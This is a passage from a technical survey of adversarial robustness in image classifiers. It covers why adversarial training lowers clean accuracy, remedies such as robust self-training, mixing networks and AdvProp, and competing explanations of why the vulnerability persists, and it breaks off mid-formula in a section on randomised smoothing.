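Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarially trained networks have difficulty with new pictures. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training pictures but only 83.51% of clean test pictures, compared with 93.81% of clean test pictures for an ordinary network. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on training pictures than on test pictures.

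One attempt to reduce this gap used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% but clean accuracy only from 84.46% to 84.69%. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24% and clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46%. With the plain adversarial objective on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. Even with dropout, a loss of more than seven points of clean accuracy remained on CIFAR-10.

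### The part caused by limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, drew a similar conclusion from Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which classified all training pictures correctly, both clean and attacked, but only 87.3% of clean test pictures. The network was therefore large enough that accuracy on clean pictures didn't conflict with accuracy on attacked ones in the training set.

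A simple problem shows how robust training can hurt accuracy on new examples. The input is usually a whole number such as 0, 1 or 2, and the correct output equals the input. A small change to the input must not change the output, so an input of 2.1 still requires an output of 2. The ideal function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is also correct at whole numbers missing from the training set. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each example, which produces a more complicated curve that is often wrong at the missing numbers. In simulations, robust training did worse than ordinary training with 40 examples but better with 25,000, which included every whole number. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from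 the shortage of data.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear example to show how even a correctly labelled extra example can reduce accuracy. The task is to learn three weights, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight but not the other two. Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the other two to 0.

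Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. An extra example, (1, 1, 0), then has the correct output 1, so the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth and the second is further away. Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in new examples. If the average squared size of the first input is 1 and that of the second is 10, and the inputs are uncorrelated, the average squared errors are

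ordinary training: 1 · (1 − 0)² + 10 · (0 − 0)² = 1

with the extra example: 1 · (1 − 0.5)² + 10 · (0 − 0.5)² = 2.75

The extra example nearly triples the error because training favours small weights, regardless of which errors will matter most on new examples.

Unlabelled examples can supply this information because they show how much each input varies. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore studied robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method of adding pseudo-labelled examples to robust training. In the linear problem, this means choosing the weights that satisfy all the constraints while keeping predictions as close as possible to the ordinary solution's. The first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to about 0.09.

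Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 photographs:

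| Training | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the photographs reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points with the plain adversarial objective, and from 11.2 to 6.7 with TRADES. Limited data therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the drop. The rest could come from still having too few photographs, from their imperfect labels, or from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness like the one Tsipras and colleagues described.

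Experiments with different amounts of labelled data have produced conflicting results. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more of the training set, and extrapolated that it would disappear with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes helped clean accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it when data was plentiful, most clearly on MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues found instead that adversarial training lowered the test error on MNIST, and attributed the difference to their own initialisation of the network.

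### A conflict in the definition of robust error

All of these arguments assume that a picture's correct class stays the same under any change within the perturbation budget. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes two requirements that are identical under this assumption. One requires a classifier to give each nearby picture its own correct class, and the other requires it to give every nearby picture the same class as the original. The two can conflict if some pictures are ambiguous.

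Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that adversarial training imposes the wrong one. The usual robust error compares the true class probabilities at the original picture x with the network's prediction at a nearby picture x′:

robust error = average of max over x′ of KL( true(x) ‖ predicted(x′) )

For example, suppose two equally common pictures, each showing either a cat or a dog, are within the perturbation budget of each other. The first has a 90% probability of showing a cat and the second 40%. A network that predicts exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible, but its robust error is 0.65 because its prediction changes between the pictures. A network that gives both pictures a 65% probability of "cat" has a robust error of only 0.15. However, it labels the second picture "cat" although a dog is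 more likely, which reduces its expected clean accuracy from 75% to 65%. Minimising robust error would therefore lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares both sets of probabilities at the same picture:

SCORE = average of max over x′ of KL( true(x′) ‖ predicted(x′) )

The correct probabilities now have an error of zero. The drawback is that nobody knows the true probabilities at every altered picture, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing KL with a true distance, one that is symmetric and for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They then prove that

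|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

R is the usual robust error measured with that distance, and C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. Lowering R reduces the upper limit on SCORE. But once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, because the network's predictions have become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional simulation, C was about 0.12, and SCORE started to rise when R fell to about that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain robust overfitting.

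Replacing KL divergence with the squared error in existing training methods reportedly improved their results under AutoAttack and, with a million DDPM-generated images, gave results near the top of RobustBench at the time.

The share of the accuracy loss that this argument explains depends on C, which nobody can measure for photographs. If nearly every picture within 8/255 of a cat picture certainly shows a cat, C is close to zero and the two definitions almost agree. In the human study, few test pictures were invalid after the attack, which suggests that the definitions differ for only a minority of pictures. RobustBench also still counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the training loss changes.

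### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

A more direct remedy is to run an ordinary network and a robust one on each picture and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix their class probabilities:

mixed = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

Suppose α = 0.6 and the robust network gives "cat" a probability of only 40% on a clean picture of a cat. If the ordinary network gives it 98%, the mixture gives it 63%, which corrects the mistake. On an attacked picture, the ordinary network may give "cat" only 5%. If the robust network gives it 90%, the mixture gives it 56% and is still right. If the robust network gives it only 60%, the mixture gives it 38% and the attack succeeds.

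Mixing the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean pictures. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that adjusts the mixture for each picture. *MixedNUTS* (2024) replaces the third network with a nonlinear formula that transforms the logits, which changes how confident the networks are but has almost no effect on their accuracy. The formula's three constants and the mixing weight come from a search, so neither network needs further training.

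| Method | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% |

MixedNUTS has the largest benefit on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of Wang, Pang and colleagues' best WideResNet-70-16 and its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.0 point lower.

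Some of this benefit comes from extra data, because the ordinary networks in MixedNUTS had first trained on large outside datasets. The combined CIFAR-10 classifier also has about 500 million parameters. Wu, Song and colleagues' vision transformer has higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than either mixture, without mixing.

### Weaker attacks on borderline pictures

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked for training examples that lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified borderline pictures, which the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. They then reduced the training attack on these pictures to a tenth of its strength, or left them unattacked.

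Robust accuracy barely changed in either case, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. A plausible reason is that a picture misclassified under an attack of 0.8/255 is unlikely to be classified correctly at 8/255, so attacking it at full strength complicates the decision boundary for little benefit. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar effect in one-step training, where smaller perturbation limits for low-confidence pictures improved both clean and robust accuracy.

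Wang, Ye and colleagues explain the effect as a mismatch between the picture and the network's internal features. They propose that as a picture moves towards its attacked version, the features in every layer should change in proportion:

h(x + μ · Δ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) )

Here h gives the features of a layer, Δ is the adversarial change, and μ runs from 0 to 1. The predicted class should stay the same, but the features may change, whereas the usual aim is to make a network completely insensitive to the perturbation.

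The training method works toward this aim indirectly. It sets a smaller, fixed attack budget for borderline pictures. It also makes two augmented versions of each picture, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalizes the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. With a 30:70 blend, for example, predictions of 90% and 70% "cat" give a target of 76%.

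Wang, Ye and colleagues report that their method balances clean and robust accuracy better than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their largest network was a WideResNet-28-10. The experiment with borderline pictures is good evidence for varying the attack strength, but it doesn't show that mismatched features cause the loss of accuracy.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

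Adversarial examples can also be used as data augmentation to improve clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual adversarial training method, which uses attacked pictures alone, doesn't achieve this on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, had 78.2% clean accuracy after this training, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

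Training first on attacked pictures and then on clean ones worked better, raising EfficientNet-B3's accuracy to 81.5%, still slightly below ordinary training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suspected that the second stage partly erased what the network had learned from attacked pictures, so they developed AdvProp, which trains on both kinds at once.

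AdvProp relies on the separate batch normalisation layers that Xie and Yuille had used for clean and attacked pictures. Each training iteration has three steps:

1. PGD attacks a batch of clean pictures, using the network with the normalisation layers for attacked pictures. The budget is between 1/255 and 4/255.
2. The clean pictures pass through the network with one set of normalisation layers, and the attacked pictures with the other. All other layers are shared.
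3. The program adds the two losses and updates the weights.

After training, AdvProp discards the normalisation layers for attacked pictures, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at least 0.6 points for networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 and at most 0.4 points for smaller ones. These are the best results from several attack strengths, and the best strength depended on the network. The larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5%, a record at the time for training without extra data.

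AdvProp with five PGD steps takes about seven times as much compute as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) uses less compute, partly by attacking only a subset of the training images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes similar uses of adversarial examples in other tasks, including answering questions about images.

### Corrupted and naturally hard pictures

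AdvProp gave larger gains on unusual pictures than on the normal ImageNet test. Xie and colleagues used three other test sets:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Its score is an average error measured relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, for example because of fog or because something hides part of the object. Despite the "A" for "adversarial", nobody has changed their pixels.
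- Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each picture with that of a painting but keeps the overall shapes.

The table shows the results for four sizes of EfficientNet, with ordinary training before each arrow and AdvProp after it:

| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7% → 66.2% | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
| B3 | 62.9% → 57.8% | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
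| B5 | 62.3% → 56.2% | 29.4% → 34.4% | 20.8% → 24.4% |
| B7 | 59.4% → 52.9% | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

All four networks improved on damaged pictures, but only the two larger ones gained much on the naturally hard photographs.

*Fast AdvProp* describes such gains as improved robustness, but the tests don't measure robustness to attack. The test images, like those in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, don't depend on the network's weights, so a network can classify them accurately and still fail under PGD.

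AdvProp also discards the normalisation layers that a robust classifier would need. Xie and Yuille's earlier network was accurate under attack when it used layers of that kind, and it had high clean accuracy when it used the kind that AdvProp keeps.

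## Why the vulnerability has not been eliminated

The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures. One explanation is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter. The experimental evidence is strongest for this explanation, although some adversarial examples don't involve such patterns. Another explanation is that training protects only against the attacks it includes. The other two are that, in high dimensions, nearly every picture is close to one the classifier gets wrong, and that robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to find. Both rest on proofs about idealised data, and the proofs' assumptions fit photographs poorly or haven't been tested.

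### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

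average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not an attacker can reverse it. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, for example, are useful but not robust.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 with most of the fragile ones removed:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against changes with a straight-line length (ℓ2) of up to 0.5.
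2. For each training picture x, they took another training picture at random and altered it until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as for x.
3. They gave the altered picture the label of x. Features that the robust network ignores still come from the random starting picture, so they no longer predict the label.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

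As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step. They tested every network on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
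| Ordinary, pictures built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ilyas and colleagues produced a partly robust network with ordinary training by changing only the training pictures. They got the same results with other network designs, so the pictures don't simply encode the first network's weights. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, especially against larger adversarial changes.

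### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The other experiment kept only the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a normal cat labelled "deer". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

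One version of the experiment assigned the wrong labels at random. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every bird "cat".

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy with the next class in the list as the target is the more surprising of the two results, because a network that learned from visible shapes would classify real cats as deer and score close to zero. The accuracy must come mostly from the tiny changes that PGD added, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

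This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both networks learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

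One objection is that when labels are random, and so unrelated to a picture's visible content, even a faint trace of a robust feature added by PGD can become predictive. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten features from a robust linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label version, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. On the version with fixed wrong labels it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly explain most of that result.

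Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using such features. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the target network, t the wrong class and y the correct one. The networks fᵢ are ten copies trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the copies right. Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with the next class in the list as the label, using a budget of 8/255:

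| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last column counts a real cat as correct if the new network labels it "deer". When trained on Nakkiran's examples, the network learned what a person would learn from the mislabelled pictures. It still learned something about the true classes from PGD examples, but at this budget it relied more on visible content.

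Nakkiran also constructed a case with no fragile patterns in the data. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two classes robustly even if an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them. It then classified almost every test picture differently after a change of only 0.01. A network trained for just one epoch was robust, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

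In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that repairing a network's errors can't remove the vulnerability as long as useful but fragile features remain, and that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's experiment is consistent with this position. It even supports the link they drew between transfer and useful features, because his examples didn't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes.

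In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the fragile features are. They trained networks on these features with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of what the same method achieved with normal pictures, compared with 79% for robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

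Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels, which weakens the claim that these features are properties of the data alone. But image classifiers normally learn from labels, so an attacker can still exploit the shortcuts.

### How many attacks use fragile patterns

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average prediction. They then divided this change by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture now belonged to another class, so the attack has altered features that all the networks use. A score near 0 indicates a flaw specific to the attacked network,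 which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1:

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Very small attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, while almost all attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 alter shared features. Adversarial training protects against both kinds, but more than a third of the attacks that still succeed at 8/255 exploit bugs, so neither kind alone explains the remaining errors.

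Adversarial training makes shared features harder to alter, but small changes can still alter them. The smallest change that did so averaged about 3/255 (0.013) for the ordinary network and 13/255 (0.051) for the adversarially trained one. For the trained network, the standard deviation across pictures was about 6/255. If its distances followed a bell curve, a change of 8/255 or less would still alter the features in about a fifth of pictures.

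Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which, like adversarial weight perturbation, trains a network against harmful changes to its weights. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the average distance at 0.013. Smoothing the loss this way seems to repair flaws specific to a network without stopping it from using the fragile features.

In a replication of the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on the altered pictures had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but 2.0% at the usual budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on it altered shared features, so ordinary training had learned fragile patterns again. A robust feature may be built from many fragile ones, and a training set can't ensure that a network combines them in the robust way.

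Fragile features may also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that robust networks classify more accurately than ordinary networks do, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to misleading fragile features.

### Training covers only the attacks it includes

A feature can be robust to one kind of change and fragile under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some cases a classifier has to choose. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable feature equal to 1 or −1 and many weak ones. Take 10,000 weak features that each average 0.03 · y, and two attackers:

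- The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.06. This reverses all the weak features but can't reverse the reliable one.
- The ℓ1 attacker can make changes whose sizes add up to 2. This is enough to turn the reliable feature from 1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak ones, which averages 300 · y.

A classifier that uses the reliable feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that adds up the weak features resists the ℓ1 attacker, but no classifier resists both. A class +1 input whose weak features have been reversed by the ℓ∞ attacker looks exactly like a class −1 input whose reliable feature has been reversed by the ℓ1 attacker. The correct answers are opposite, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over both attacks, a classifier's error is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer to every input.

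Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small rotations and shifts. They caution that the data distributions in their proofs are much simpler than real data.

They found a smaller conflict in experiments on real pictures. They attacked each training picture in several ways and trained on the most harmful version. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of attack together usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each kind separately. The true increase may be larger, because *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that restarting the attacks might lower the robust accuracies for CIFAR-10.

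Training an MNIST network on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together worked much worse. The network seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients lowered its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to mask its gradients against two of the three kinds of attack, so training with strong PGD attacks doesn't always prevent gradient masking.

A network that resists each attack separately may not resist a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for linear classifiers, mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations can give the attacker an advantage over choosing the better of the two for each picture. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes gives no such advantage.

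### Distortions that training did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks against six attacks not used in training. One alters the image within a limit on its ℓ1 distance from the original, one warps the image, and one changes it in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The others add fog, snowflakes or a striped texture. Each attack searches for the most harmful version of its change. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to cause an error.

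Kang and colleagues compared each network with the best result of training directly against the attack:

score = 100 · (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from direct training)

Both sums cover the same six attack strengths. If a network's accuracies add up to 150 points and the best ones to 300, its score is 50. The table gives results for 100 ImageNet classes, with the average over the six unforeseen attacks in the last column:

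| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness transfers to attacks not used in training. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 tripled the score against such unforeseen attacks. Raising the limit beyond 8/255 lowered that score, even where it still raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks. Training against ℓ2 changes transferred better, but its best score, 50.7, is only about half of what training directly against each attack achieves.

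Larger networks and more data have since helped robustness to changes limited by one distance measure carry over to changes limited by another, as AdvXL's results against ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes show. Those results are weaker evidence of robustness to fog or warping, and leading RobustBench classifiers remain vulnerable to diffusion-based attacks.

Physical attacks also have different limits from attacks that make small changes across an image. OpenAI's summary of Kang and colleagues' work mentions fake eyeglasses and stickers. A sticker covers a small area but can change every pixel there completely, so a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value excludes it.

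Robustness to one kind of image change transfers poorly to others, so even a perfect robust accuracy score on CIFAR-10 would leave classifiers open to other attacks. Poor transfer can't explain why that score stops at about 74%, because the CIFAR-10 test uses the same kind of change as the training.

### Whether geometry makes errors unavoidable

When inputs have many dimensions, even a small set of errors can be close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3.

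Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and the errors form a round cap at the top. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is about 1.27 from the cap in a straight line. In 500 dimensions, nearly all points are close to the equator, because their height typically varies by only 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap containing 1% of the points starts at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point needs to move only about 0.10 to reach it, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

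For a given error rate, a classifier's errors are farthest from the other points on the sphere, on average, when they form a round cap. Gilmer and colleagues proved that even this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, if the error rate stays fixed. In 500 dimensions, doubling it from 0.10 to 0.20 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about four in a million. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack could still find points it misclassified.

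Adversarial examples are still avoidable on the spheres, because a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors. The theorem shows only that a classifier with any noticeable clean error can't be robust on such data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to pictures whose pixel values fill the range from 0 to 1. It applies to every class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture of such a class is misclassified, or within ℓ2 distance ε of a misclassified picture, with a probability of at least

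1 − V · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

V measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures and larger if the class occupies only part of them. With V = 1, a change of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.3% of pictures. Such a change is small, since two random pictures of CIFAR-10 size are about 23 apart.

Real classes are far more concentrated. A class spread evenly over 90% of the range of each of the 3,072 values would occupy only 0.9³⁰⁷² of all possible pictures, so V would be about 10¹⁴⁰. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 10, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of only 1.74.

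The argument is also weaker for ℓ∞ changes. Suppose a classifier's answer depends only on whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. A change of length 0.5 can always reverse the answer, as the theorem requires. But if no value may change by more than 8/255, the attacker succeeds on only about 6% of uniformly distributed images.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) considers pictures that a smooth generator makes from lists of normally distributed random numbers, without assuming that classes are spread widely. If a classifier divides these lists into two equally common classes, at least half of the lists lie within 0.67 of the other class, however many numbers each list contains. For comparison, a list of 100 numbers typically lies at a distance of about 10 from zero. If moving a list by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most L, an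 attacker can therefore change the classifier's answer on half of the pictures by altering each one by at most 0.67 · L.

This result also applies to the correct labels. If a smooth generator produces cats and dogs equally often, half of its pictures are near a picture whose true class is different. Some of the changes covered by the theorem would therefore turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

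### What real pictures and human vision suggest

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the geometric explanation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They looked for a set of pictures, containing 5% of the data for example, that attackers could reach by small changes from as few other pictures as possible. If even the hardest set to reach were close to nearly every picture, every classifier with a 5% error rate would be vulnerable. They found sets that were much harder to reach than the errors of the best robust networks of the time. Geometry therefore permits more robust classifiers than training had produced, though the experiment doesn't provide a way to train one.

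Ilyas and colleagues also point out that fundamental geometric barriers can't fully explain why some classifiers on the same datasets are reasonably robust. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 94% clean accuracy has reached 74% robust accuracy, which would be impossible if an error rate of 6% put almost every picture within 8/255 of an error.

Human vision is another counterexample, though an imperfect one. A limit on every possible classifier would apply to people too, yet people easily recognise most pictures that fool ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several studies in which human or animal vision was vulnerable. In one, attacks on ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had little time to look. In another, attacks affected individual neurons in primates' visual systems.

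Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures is estimated to be at most about 90%, partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. The estimate therefore doesn't support the idea that every classifier must misclassify some pictures that are close to unambiguous ones.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Every practical training method may fail to find a robust classifier, even if one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018, published in 2019), proved that for a broad range of problems, a learner with unlimited computing time needs relatively few examples to find a robust classifier if one exists. Such a learner can test every candidate against the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

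They then constructed a problem in which no faster method of a certain kind works. In almost every direction, both classes look like the same Gaussian noise. Along one hidden direction, they form alternating bands, separated by gaps wide enough that a small change can't move a point from one band to the next. A classifier that knows the direction is both accurate and robust.

Each input also contains a very small signal that reveals the label. As Ilyas and colleagues observe, it works like a fragile feature, because a classifier can use it to achieve perfect clean accuracy but an attacker can easily erase it. An accurate classifier is therefore easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires finding the hidden direction.

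The proof covers learners that use only averages over the data, measured with limited precision. Most training methods in common use work this way, including gradient descent, which averages the gradients of many examples. Because the bands are arranged so that simple averages match those of normal noise, an average gives almost no information about the hidden direction unless it happens to test a direction close to it. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the work needed to find the hidden one.

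This result proves that robust learning can be exponentially harder than ordinary learning for a specially designed distribution. Nobody has shown that the robust features of photographs are hidden in this way. On CIFAR-10, standard gradient training finds partly robust classifiers, and extra images steadily improve them. This fits the sample-size limits of Schmidt and colleagues better than it fits exponential hardness, although a milder computational obstacle could still slow progress.

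### Guaranteed robustness

Certified defences guarantee that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction for a given picture. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture, is the main method for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact size of its guarantee. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, the prediction can't change as long as the change to the picture has a length below

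R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

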